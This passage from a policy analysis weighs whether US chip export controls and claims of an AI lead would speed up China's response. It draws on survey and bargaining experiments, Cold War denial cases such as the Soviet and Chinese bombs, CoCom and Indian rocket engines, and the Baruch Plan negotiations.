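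Staged transfers would depend least on the next government's goodwill, because a president can cancel next year's chip sales but can't easily take back chips already running in Chinese data centres. Those chips would lose value within a few years as better ones appeared, so China's guarantee would be temporary and the United States would keep some leverage over the next stage.

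## Experiments on mistrust, contests and shifting power

Researchers use small experiments that randomly give people different information or rules and compare how they behave, because no one can observe the same rivalry between the United States and China both with and without chip controls. Most subjects are ordinary citizens or students, so the results are better evidence of how people react to threats and offers than of how the Chinese government would react.

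### How the two publics see each other

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States for *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). They found evidence of the thinking behind the security dilemma in both publics, and it was stronger among Chinese respondents. An American who predicts China's reaction to a chip ban by asking how Americans would react may therefore expect too little alarm.

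Kertzer and his colleagues also tested a popular remedy, asking people to consider the other side's point of view. According to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, published in The Journal of Politics, this idea has informed the foreign policy doctrines of the last two Democratic administrations in Washington. In the experiments, taking the rival's perspective often made respondents favour escalation. Kertzer and his colleagues think it can backfire when people feel that the rival threatens their identity or goals. Someone who imagines Beijing's position may conclude that Beijing is frightened, or that it wants something the United States can't give. Abbe (2026) warns American policymakers about the same risk in a monograph on how the two countries perceive each other.

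The preprint *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reports that perspective-taking reduces support for escalation, while nationalism increases it, especially among people who think the other side is hostile. This differs from existing Chinese and American survey data. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, so it deserves less weight, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat either effect as settled. Critics who urge American officials to consider how a chip ban looks from Beijing can't assume that this would make the officials more conciliatory.

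Other remedies have also done little. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, prompting them to consider four things that scholars expect to calm a security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these easily reduced how threatening the other country seemed. But a survey prompt is much weaker than a real change in a country's weapons, so the result is stronger evidence against reassuring speeches than against Jervis's advice to build visibly defensive forces. The second survey took place less than a year after the October 2022 chip rules, but the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine also came between the two surveys, so comparing them can't isolate the effect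 of the rules.

### Hostile descriptions and claims of victory

In his letter about Amodei's essay, Falcucci cites a study that he says found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more reluctant to cooperate with them against common threats. He doesn't name the study, so the claim is hard to check, and he concedes that it was about the public, not political leaders.

Other experiments give the claim some support. In one, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews in which experts described economic interdependence with China more positively or more negatively. Those who saw the positive interviews made fewer pre-emptive strikes against Chinese people in the experiment, but not against Japanese people. The negative interviews made viewers angrier about China's rise and led to more strikes. Most of the strikes were defensive, which fits the spiral model better than the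 idea that angry people simply want to do harm. The sample was small, and the interviews were about trade rather than AI.

Saying that a lead is narrowing may have a similar effect, even without hostile language. Early results from another survey experiment suggest that people most readily treat trade as a security matter when they hear that the power gap between the United States and China is shrinking. Hearing this had more effect than statements by political leaders. If the same is true of AI, a report that Chinese models are only six months behind could harden American opinion.

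Evidence from Chinese respondents matters more for the claim that American statements provoke China. Quek, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, and Alastair Iain Johnston ran a survey experiment in China in 2015 on how a leader could justify concessions in a territorial dispute. They tried five approaches:

- promising to use economic sanctions instead of force;
- appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country;
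- pointing out that conflict would harm China's development;
- accepting mediation by the United Nations;
- giving way to American military threats.

The first four justifications raised approval of the leader above the level for making concessions without one. Giving way to American threats lowered approval, especially among nationalists and hawks. The result suggests that a Chinese leader could defend an AI agreement more easily as a way to protect China's development than as a response to American pressure, although a chip ban differs from a military threat and AI differs from disputed territory. American officials who want to negotiate from strength could therefore make an agreement harder for that leader to defend if they advertise their strength.

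Quek and Samuel Chan found that the Chinese government's methods of persuasion could make citizens more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they didn't always change how citizens felt about that rival. The methods worked less well on highly patriotic citizens. Public anger may therefore make a deal politically harder without ruling it out.

The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page describes a similar experiment from the US-China trade war. Researchers found ways of presenting a retreat as a win that reduced the damage to the Chinese government's standing with its public. Similar claims by the United States about itself could undermine this effort, even if the United States was the one backing down. An American president who announced an AI agreement as a victory over China might please voters but make it harder for Beijing to keep its side.

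### Whether assurances get through

Costly signals are supposed to make promises more believable than words alone. Quek tested this in three controlled experiments for a 2016 article. Players with a strong reason to stand firm were more likely to spend money to prove it, as the theory predicts. But their opponents gave way less often than those sending the signals expected. A sacrifice that seems convincing to US officials might likewise have little effect on Chinese officials.

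*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts costly signals into four types, based on when the government pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later. In the paper's example of an American nuclear base abroad, building the base is a sunk cost and maintaining it is an instalment cost. The table applies the four types to a promise to relax chip controls, using invented examples.

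| | The cost doesn't depend on later conduct | The cost depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk cost: the United States builds a joint inspection centre. | Reducible cost: it pays a deposit and gets the money back when it lifts the controls. |
| **Paid later** | Instalment cost: it commits itself to running the centre for ten years. | Tied hands: it pays a penalty only if it breaks its promise. |

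Quek tested the four types online with a national sample of American adults, according to the supplement to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. For three of them, a low-cost signal was no more believable than one with no cost, and only a high cost improved credibility. With reducible costs, even a low cost helped. A small unilateral gesture, such as a short delay in training a model, might therefore win no trust, while a deposit of the same value might win some.

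Instalment costs can also create a commitment problem of their own, because a later government may stop paying.

Politicians may respond to costly signals better than Quek's players did. In an experiment by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, members of Israel's parliament found both sunk costs and tied hands persuasive as evidence of resolve. The strength of this effect depended on the members' general views on foreign policy, not their military or political experience. The same American concession could therefore convince one Chinese official and leave another suspicious.

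These experiments mostly concern resolve, which is a willingness to fight or stand firm. Peaceful intentions may be harder to prove. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment with a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took the mobilisation of even a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but didn't take the withdrawal of a large part as conciliatory. If Chinese officials have the same bias, a new export ban will easily persuade them that the United States is hostile, and lifting it later won't change their minds. The same bias might lead Americans to dismiss a real Chinese slowdown as a trick.

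First impressions also matter, especially in groups, and governments usually make such decisions in groups. In a large experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less in response to new information. A government is therefore least likely to reassure a rival if it first announces a plan to stay ahead and offers reassurance several years later.

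Public promises of restraint may still help. In work listed by the University of Hong Kong, Quek found that leaders lose public support if they enter a conflict after promising not to fight, which makes such promises somewhat more credible. A promise of restraint is less useful for chip controls, because tightening an export rule is much less dramatic than going to war.

### Bargaining when power is about to shift

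*The Dark Side of the Future* (Dustin Tingley, 2011) tested the commitment problem with 72 students. In each pair, the rising player offered to divide a resource worth 1 point, and the declining player accepted or refused. After a refusal, each player lost 0.2 points and a lottery gave one of them the whole resource for the rest of the game. The rising player's chance of winning the lottery was 30 per cent in the first round and 70 per cent in every later round. Players received a dollar for each point.

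After each round, half the students had a 30 per cent chance of playing another, and the other half had a 70 per cent chance. In theory, the declining player should refuse every offer in the first round when *δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)², where *δ* is the chance of another round, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising player's chances of winning now and later, and *c* is the cost of fighting.

- With a *δ* of 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.018. The declining player should fight even if the rising player offers everything.
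- With a *δ* of 0.3, the left side is −0.09 and the right side is 0.098. The declining player should accept an offer of about 0.73 or more.

When one player's power is declining, players cooperate less if they expect to meet again, contrary to the usual view that this helps cooperation. The declining player loses more from a long relationship because it will spend more of it as the weaker side.

Students played each of the 11 others in their session, then played them all again. The table shows the percentage of first-round offers they refused.

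| | First time, *δ* = 0.3 | First time, *δ* = 0.7 | Second time, *δ* = 0.3 | Second time, *δ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All offers** | 55 | 54 | 51 | 63 |
| **Offers of 0.5 or more** | 38 | 48 | 45 | 61 |
| **Offers of 0.7 or more** | 24 | 43 | 35 | 61 |

A longer future had its clearest effect on generous offers, raising refusals by 26 percentage points once the players had some experience. Across all offers it raised refusals by 12 points, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The players also often departed from the theory's predictions. About two in five accepted generous offers that they should have refused, and about a third refused offers close to or above the level they should have accepted.

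Tingley found signs that players learned to behave more as the theory predicts. He repeated the game with students in a game theory class, some of whom had already heard a lecture on repeated games. Those students made larger offers than the others. They also refused offers more often, although the margin of error for that difference included no effect. Strategists in Beijing and Washington have presumably thought about long rivalries more than most students, which might make them readier to act early.

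When American officials call a lead in AI permanent, they lengthen the period in which China expects to be the weaker side, which by Tingley's reasoning makes a generous offer today less attractive. But his players could only accept or fight, not copy the rising player's technology or work harder to catch up. The experiment therefore supports concern about preventive action but doesn't test whether a rival would speed up.

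Power shifted by the same amount in both of Tingley's treatments, so he measured the effect of a longer future, not of the shift itself. Quek (2013) studied the commitment problem directly in *Rationalist Causes of War* and found that it sharply increased conflict between players. In the article that followed, hiding information from players had no significant effect on conflict when power was shifting. This supports Fearon's argument that better knowledge of American intentions wouldn't be enough to reassure a declining China.

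Enforcement helped in Quek's experiments, whether it came from outside, from the players themselves or as a side effect of something else. That is more encouraging for proposals to give China a share in assets it could defend without American goodwill than for a treaty that Washington would have to enforce against itself.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found in their experiment that wars caused by shifting power almost disappeared when fighting was very costly, provided that the rising side made a large enough offer in the first stage. Open war between nuclear powers would be that costly, but keeping the chip controls during talks, as Amodei proposes, makes it harder to offer enough. The result also gives little reason to expect restraint over covert sabotage, which would be much less costly than war.

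In an article listed by the University of Hong Kong, Quek reports a similar calming effect in laboratory games with a nuclear option. Two players mostly remained peaceful even though striking first gave an advantage, but players in larger groups were much more willing to strike. Models of an AI race usually have only two states, but a real crisis could involve other nuclear powers with their own fears about superintelligence.

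### Overspending in contests

Contest experiments bear more directly on whether rivals speed up, because players choose how much to spend on winning. They typically spend much more than theory predicts. This general overspending doesn't show how a player responds to a handicap, so critics of chip controls can't infer from it that China would overspend in response to them.

In the Tullock contest, for example, doubling the rival's cost reduces its effort from 25 to 11. If players made 50% more effort than they should in both situations, the rival's effort would fall from about 38 to 17. The rival would overspend in both situations, but the control would still discourage it. The evidence would support the critics only if overspending increased after the handicap.

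Why players overspend also matters. Suppose a prize is worth 100 to a player, and beating the opponent is worth another 50. An announcement that doubles the value of the prize to 200 raises the total stakes from 150 to 250, an increase of two-thirds, which isn't enough to outweigh a control that doubles the player's costs. A rival that already wanted to win for its own sake would therefore be harder to provoke into extra effort, which fits the supporters' argument that China was determined to lead in AI before the controls.

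### From students and voters to governments

The experiments can be relevant to leaders' decisions even though leaders have better information than survey respondents and much more to lose than students playing for a few dollars. Kertzer analysed 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Differences in their political attitudes often came from the kinds of people who join the elite, not from elites' expertise.

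In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish policies, including reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Diverse groups did no better. A Chinese leadership that consults many advisers could still dismiss an American offer partly because the United States made it.

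Time pressure may make this worse. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer concluded from a time-pressure experiment and three other studies that people tend to favour retaliation and standing firm when they rely on intuition, and diplomacy when they think carefully. If AI improves so fast that governments have only days to react, they may rely more on the deterrence model because they have no time to consider anything else.

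American officials also work under professional pressures that laboratory subjects don't face. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 people who work on American foreign policy and surveyed nearly 500. They found a wide range of opinions about China, but many participants thought the profession suffered from "hawkflation" or groupthink. Some American statements about winning the AI race may therefore be harsher than the private views of the people who made them, but Beijing has to respond to what they say publicly.

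The elites in these studies are mostly American or Israeli. Chinese leaders may share the same biases, but they work in a different political system and have different reasons to distrust Washington. Surveys of Chinese citizens cannot show how the Politburo weighs a chip ban against the cost of a larger semiconductor budget.

### What a simulated AI race can add

Simulation games let players race, spy, threaten and negotiate in the same session. In Intelligence Rising, the best-known game about AI competition, teams play governments and AI companies while facilitators decide the results of their actions. The facilitators, who have run dozens of games since 2020, report that races often made the simulated world less stable, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last.

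These games are useful for finding moves that a simple model leaves out, such as a company resisting its own government. They are much weaker as evidence of how often a real race would occur. Designers decide in advance what advanced AI can do and how quickly it arrives, and players who know the game is about an AI race may start one because they think that is the point. If the rules give victory to the first team to build a superintelligence, frequent racing mainly reflects that rule. Facilitators' judgements also affect whether sabotage works or an inspection catches cheating.

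The controlled experiments give the most support to the second and fourth of the critics' four claims, that people read a rival's measures as threats and that they doubt its later offers. They don't test the third, that a rival denied a key resource speeds up its own effort. A contest game could test this by doubling one player's costs in half of the sessions and, in some of those sessions, having the opponent also announce that it intended to stay as far ahead as possible. If the hindered player made more effort only after the announcement, the critics would be right that announcements speed up rivals but wrong that denying them resources does so by itself.

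## Historical cases in which a lead or a denial met a response

Several governments have lost access to something they needed, a situation the experiments leave out. To judge whether the loss sped up their efforts, historians can check what each government was already doing, when it learned of the lead or the denial, and what else changed at the time.

### The Soviet bomb

American secrecy about the wartime bomb project gave a Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, evidence that it existed. He noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics, concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 urging him to start one too. A 1995 review in The New York Review of Books finds it unclear whether the letter would have mattered by itself, because Soviet spies had already supplied better evidence.

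In October 1941 an agent in London passed Moscow the Maud Report, in which British scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian says nothing happened for almost a year because the German army was advancing on Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin authorised a research project in September 1942, but it stayed small. Its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, was still pleading with Beria for more support in September 1944, according to a letter listed on the Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail* page.

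The Soviet Union responded to Hiroshima within two weeks. On 20 August 1945 the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) set up a Special Committee under Beria to supervise all work on atomic energy. Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like," according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme in some way.

Stalin had known for years that the Americans were trying to build a bomb, but he made his own the state's first priority only after they showed at Hiroshima that theirs worked. The end of the war also freed workers and money, but that alone doesn't seem to explain the change. In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway, so Hiroshima probably sped up the programme without changing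 its aim. Stalin feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the peace settlement, though he didn't expect it to attack soon.

The Americans also tried to deny the Soviet Union uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. American troops had removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that was due to join the Soviet occupation zone, and Groves had arranged the bombing of a plant near Berlin that made uranium metal. Soviet intelligence knew about both. A Soviet team found another 100 tons that the Americans had missed, which Kurchatov thought saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. In 1946 the Soviet Union discovered large uranium deposits in its zone of Germany.

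Holloway's figures for 1951 suggest that about half of the programme's workers were looking for uranium or mining it. The denial made the Soviet bomb more expensive and may have delayed it, but the denial couldn't last, because uranium turned out to be fairly common once a government searched hard enough. Kurchatov's first target date was 1947, so the test on 29 August 1949 came two years late, though it still shocked Americans, who had expected it later.

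President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. The announcement can't have started the Soviet effort, because Kurchatov had turned to the hydrogen bomb right after the 1949 test. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. His testimony supports the view that some rivals race whatever the leading country says.

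### Two allies that lost their help

In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned the sharing of nuclear information even with close allies. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, and Prime Minister Clement Attlee had been asking Truman to keep cooperating. On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. Britain could hardly afford it, and the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

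Britain's ambition to build a bomb predated the American law, although the formal decision came after it. Brown dates the first contingency plans for making plutonium to September 1945. Two months later Winston Churchill told Parliament that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody objected. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022) says the 1947 decision formalised what many had assumed since Hiroshima. The American law removed the cheaper option of sharing the work and gave ministers who already wanted independence a better argument. In 1958, a year after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, the United States resumed nuclear cooperation, which suggests that a country can sometimes win back access by showing that it can manage without it.

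China lost Soviet help more gradually. In October 1957 Moscow promised to deliver a sample atomic bomb for teaching. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives, describes how the Soviets then stalled. They asked for a special storeroom, found fault with it when it was ready, and left the sample in sealed railway wagons. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership approved a letter to Beijing that called the delay temporary and gave the test-ban talks in Geneva as the reason. Nikita Khrushchev had other reasons. China had shelled an island off Taiwan in 1958 without consulting him, and he feared that Mao was too reckless to have nuclear weapons. By the end of August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had left.

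In July 1959, the month after the Soviet letter, Premier Zhou Enlai passed on the decision to start from the beginning with China's own resources. The ministry in charge cut other projects and planned to master the technology within five years and have bombs in stock within eight. The project was later named 596, after the year and month of the letter. China tested a bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the letter.

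Mao had meant to use Soviet aid for a weapons programme from the start, so China would probably have built the bomb even if Moscow had kept helping. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal of aid may have slowed the work considerably and strengthened his resolve. Of the 30 nuclear projects the Soviet Union had promised to help build, only nine were complete by September 1960, and nine others shut down for lack of equipment and materials. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that China didn't depend on Soviet aid, because it was still on course for a test in 1964 or 1965, but Shen and Xia think a 1964 test would have been impossible without the earlier aid. Both accounts could be right about the effect of the cut-off, since China had already received much of what it needed by 1959. A Soviet diplomat in Beijing later called the cut-off a blunder that came too late to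 stop the bomb and cost Moscow its leverage.

The denial therefore made China try harder but achieve less, at least for a while. The first three claims in the critics' argument were true of China in 1959, but the denial probably didn't bring the bomb any sooner.

### Gilpatric's speech and the missiles in Cuba

The Cold War's clearest example of an announcement that sped up a rival is the Soviet claim to a missile lead that didn't exist. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Khrushchev boasted of missiles he didn't have. *JFK: The Last Speech* recounts that John Kennedy believed the Soviets were ahead and campaigned on the issue in 1960. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the supposed missile gap contributed to the American decision to put missiles in Europe, eventually 60 in Britain, 30 in Italy and 15 in Turkey. As president, Kennedy ordered a large expansion of American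 forces. The Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles at the time, so the Americans were responding to Sputnik, Khrushchev's claims and their own poor intelligence.

Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was far ahead. On 21 October 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric said so publicly, telling a business audience that even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. Two days later the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, told a Communist Party congress that the threat didn't frighten him. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off the largest bomb ever tested. Khrushchev had announced the test on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so it was not planned as a reply to the speech.

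In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to put medium-range missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much American talk of superiority influenced his decision.

Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis* gives American rhetoric a large part in the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba. The Kennedy team's boasts and its hints that it might use nuclear weapons first "stung" Khrushchev, who saw Cuba as a way to threaten American cities without waiting a decade for long-range missiles he could barely afford. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reconstructed the calculations of leaders on both sides and found that American threats in 1962 provoked more than they restrained, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *We All Lost the Cold War*.

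But Khrushchev had other reasons for putting missiles in Cuba. The United States had backed a failed invasion of the island in 1961, and History News Network's *New book lays out for the first time the full story* treats continuing American threats to Cuba as an important cause. HistoryNet describes a plan for a diplomatic showdown in November 1962, when Khrushchev would reveal the missiles and demand concessions on Berlin, Laos and nuclear testing. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives the most emphasis to his low opinion of Kennedy. At the end of 1961, about two months after Gilpatric's speech, Khrushchev told Soviet officials that Kennedy lacked the courage to face a serious challenge.

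Gilpatric's show of strength evidently didn't persuade Khrushchev that Kennedy was strong, which weakens the usual defence of such speeches. The episode only partly fits the critics' account, because Khrushchev felt inferior in missiles but not in nerve, and that combination made a gamble attractive.

Khrushchev also knew before the speech that his forces were behind. He learned from it that the Americans knew this too, so he could no longer rely on bluff. Even if Gilpatric had kept quiet, the United States would still have had about 200 intercontinental missiles in 1962 to the Soviet Union's roughly 36, as well as missiles in Turkey and a hostile policy towards Cuba. The speech probably hastened Khrushchev's search for a quick remedy, but the American build-up created the need for one. He took a dangerous short cut, much like the follower in Stafford and colleagues' model who is behind but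 not hopelessly so.

The later Soviet build-up is even harder to attribute to a speech. In 1962 and 1963 the Soviet Union began developing the two missiles that would make up much of its later force. The American force stopped growing in 1967 at 1,054 intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union passed that number around the end of the decade and kept building. The retreat from Cuba had humiliated the Soviet leadership, and the leaders who removed Khrushchev in 1964 were more generous to the armed forces. A wish to close the gap can explain the build-up until the two sides were level, but not why it continued afterwards.

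### Computers, satellites and rocket engines

In 1949 the United States and its allies began coordinating their export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which lasted until 1994. They restricted machine tools, computers and later chipmaking equipment. The Soviet bloc responded with theft, front companies and copying. In the late 1960s Moscow chose to base its main family of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in 1972. Copying saved design work but meant starting years behind IBM.

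The Soviet Union remained behind in computing throughout, but CoCom may not have been the reason. Central planning gave factories little reason to improve their products, and civilian technology also lagged in many fields that CoCom barely touched. The effect of the most famous breach of CoCom's rules is also disputed. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which American officials said had made Soviet submarine propellers quieter. Critics replied that Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

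East Germany is the clearest example of a country that spent heavily without catching up. From 1977 its government poured billions of marks into microelectronics, and its secret police smuggled in Western equipment. In September 1988 engineers presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a prototype one-megabit memory chip. Japanese companies were already mass-producing such chips, which East Germany never managed to do before it collapsed. The embargo had made a domestic industry more valuable but also more expensive to build, and a small planned economy couldn't cover the added cost.

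The quickest response to American export controls on satellites came from a third country. In 1999, after two American companies were investigated for helping China analyse failed rocket launches, Congress put commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. A foreign satellite with even one controlled American part then needed American permission to travel to a Chinese launch site. The French manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space began selling "ITAR-free" satellites without such parts, and China launched one in 2007. China also developed its own large communications satellite and sold versions to Nigeria and Venezuela.

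American companies blamed the rules for a steep fall in their share of the satellite market, though demand had also slumped after the telecommunications boom. The supposedly ITAR-free satellites still used some American parts. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay a penalty for exports that included chips used in them, and the European company Thales Alenia ended the line. Even so, the rules had given Thales Alenia a reason it wouldn't otherwise have had to design out American parts.

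China's supercomputers are the most recent of these cases and the closest to AI. In early 2015 the American government refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer, because it believed China used such machines for nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which was almost three times as fast and ran on Chinese processors. Many people took this as proof that the ban had backfired.

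The Sunway would almost certainly have existed without the ban. Designing a processor and building a machine around it usually takes several years, and an earlier Chinese supercomputer had used processors from the same family in 2011. The ban did delay the computer it was aimed at. Its operators replaced the Intel parts with Chinese ones and had the upgraded machine running by 2018, two or three years late. The ban therefore also created a customer for a Chinese chip.

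A denial can delay a country for much longer, as it did with India's rocket engines. In 1991 India agreed to buy cryogenic engines from Russia, along with the technology to make them. These engines burn very cold liquid fuel and can lift heavy satellites. The United States objected that the deal would help India build missiles, imposed sanctions in 1992, and in 1993 persuaded Russia to sell a few engines without the technology. India began its own project in 1994. Its first engine failed in flight in 2010, and its first successful flight came in January 2014.

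Although India was not racing the United States, the denial clearly made it try harder to build its own engine. It still needed 20 years, but the denial was not the only obstacle. In 1994 police arrested the head of the engine project on spying charges that investigators later found to be false. India could also keep launching with the Russian engines, which made its own engine less urgent.

### Why some denials lasted longer

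| Denial | What the country already had | Its own version | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear information to Britain, August 1946** | Scientists back from the Manhattan Project | Test in October 1952 | 6 years |
| **Sample bomb to China, June 1959** | Soviet designs, equipment and training | Test in October 1964 | 5 years |
| **Engine technology to India, July 1993** | A few complete engines, but no know-how | First successful flight in January 2014 | 20 years |
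| **Processors to Chinese supercomputing centres, early 2015** | A family of Chinese processors in use since 2011 | Sunway in June 2016 | Under 18 months |

These countries had very different aims and budgets, so the table can't provide a formula. Still, delays were shorter where the country had already acquired much of the knowledge. Late controls therefore tend to provoke a response without causing much delay. Supporters of the chip controls can use this to argue for acting early and broadly, while critics can ask whether October 2022 was early enough.

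It also mattered whether the rival's target stayed fixed. A bomb needs a fixed amount of material, and Soviet physicists had calculated in 1941 that about 10 kilograms would be enough. Once a country had tested a bomb, the denial had failed for good. By the time East Germany had a prototype chip, however, the companies it was copying were preparing the next generation.

### Where AI differs from the Cold War cases

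AI is more of a moving target than the atomic bomb was. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, defends them partly on this basis in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026). He says the controls become more punishing over time because each generation of leading models needs more compute. A Chinese laboratory that trains one excellent model on a limited supply of chips hasn't escaped the denial in the way the Soviet Union did when it tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

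The chip supply chain is also much narrower than uranium's, since by McGuire's count five companies make most of the advanced chipmaking machines. Groves thought the United States controlled most of the world's uranium, but geologists could find more. A country without advanced chipmaking machines has to learn to make them, which is closer to India's problem with rocket engines. This difference is the best historical argument that chip controls could hold for a long time. The argument assumes that allies keep taking part, and the ITAR-free satellites show how an ally's companies can otherwise profit by making sales that American companies can't.

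Copying a rival is faster in AI than it was with the atomic bomb. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but Kurchatov still needed four years of reactor building before he could test a copy. A laboratory can gain some of a stronger AI model's abilities much sooner by distilling it. Abiri argues that AI capabilities spread quickly because they are a form of software with both civilian and military uses. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, concedes that distillation helps followers more as American models improve, but says it can't replace the chips needed to run a model for many users. When he spoke, Chinese companies could also legally rent American cloud services to train models on chips they couldn't buy, an option the Soviet Union never had with American reactors.

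Satellites settled the argument over the missile gap, but AI capability is harder to measure, because a photograph of a data centre doesn't show how capable its models are. False fears of a gap could therefore last longer in AI, and the missile gap suggests they could speed up the side that is actually ahead. Public tests and released models limit how wrong estimates can be, though a laboratory can keep its best system secret.

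Private companies build most AI, but governments ran every bomb programme, and Stalin could order a ruined country to put the bomb first. Chinese AI companies mainly want good chips, so the satellite and supercomputer cases are better guides to their behaviour than the Soviet response to Hiroshima. That response is a better guide to what the Chinese government might do if it saw an American system demonstrate a decisive military ability.

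How effective a denial must be depends on how long the leader needs it to last. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire, recalls the head of a leading AI laboratory telling him that the controls had to slow China for only three or four years, because the race would then be over. Most of the delays in the table were longer than that, though none of those countries could learn by querying the leader's product. Mallaby doubts that the race would end so neatly, because companies and armies need years to put new AI systems to use. If he is right, the leader would have to maintain the denial for much longer than Britain and China took to build their own bombs.

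## Cold War negotiations conducted from a lead

A leader that intends to negotiate later needs both a lasting advantage and a rival willing to accept its terms. During the Cold War, the United States repeatedly negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons while ahead in one of the technologies under discussion, and asked Soviet leaders to trust its promises about what would come next. They believed some and rejected others, and the surviving records often show why.

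### The Baruch Plan

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, predicted that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last three or four years at most. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreements could protect the country from the bigger bombs an arms race would produce. In March 1946 a government committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal turned this idea into a plan, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which proposed that the United States reveal what it knew in stages.

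Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. A new international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. Governments that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which the great powers could no longer veto. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), set out an order of events.

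1. Governments negotiate a treaty. The United States reveals only enough to make its proposals understandable.
2. Governments ratify the treaty and set up the authority, which surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them. The United States releases more information as each stage requires.
3. Once the whole system is working, including the punishments, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of the ones it has and hands over its remaining know-how.

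The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and give up control of its atomic plants while the United States could still build bombs. Baruch gave no date for the last step, and he made the American contribution subject to the country's "constitutional processes", so the Senate could refuse. He also said that a country "must have more than words to reassure it" before it gives up a winning weapon. He was explaining American caution, but a Soviet delegate could have made the same argument against giving up the chance to build such a weapon.

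Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later by proposing the reverse sequence. Governments would first sign a ban on making and using atomic weapons. They would then destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six (*Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time, National Library of New Zealand). Each state would punish offenders on its own territory. Gromyko thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and he complained that no country had the right to tell others to accept its plan or get no treaty (*Atomic Energy Control*, Papers Past).

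Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were making them. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, pointed out that 30 countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacterial weapons in 1925, yet all the major powers had kept researching these weapons and held large stocks during the war. But the United States would still have known how to make atomic bombs and could have rebuilt its arsenal if the ban had collapsed. If the Soviet Union had stopped work under Baruch's plan, it would have had no bomb and no experience of making one.

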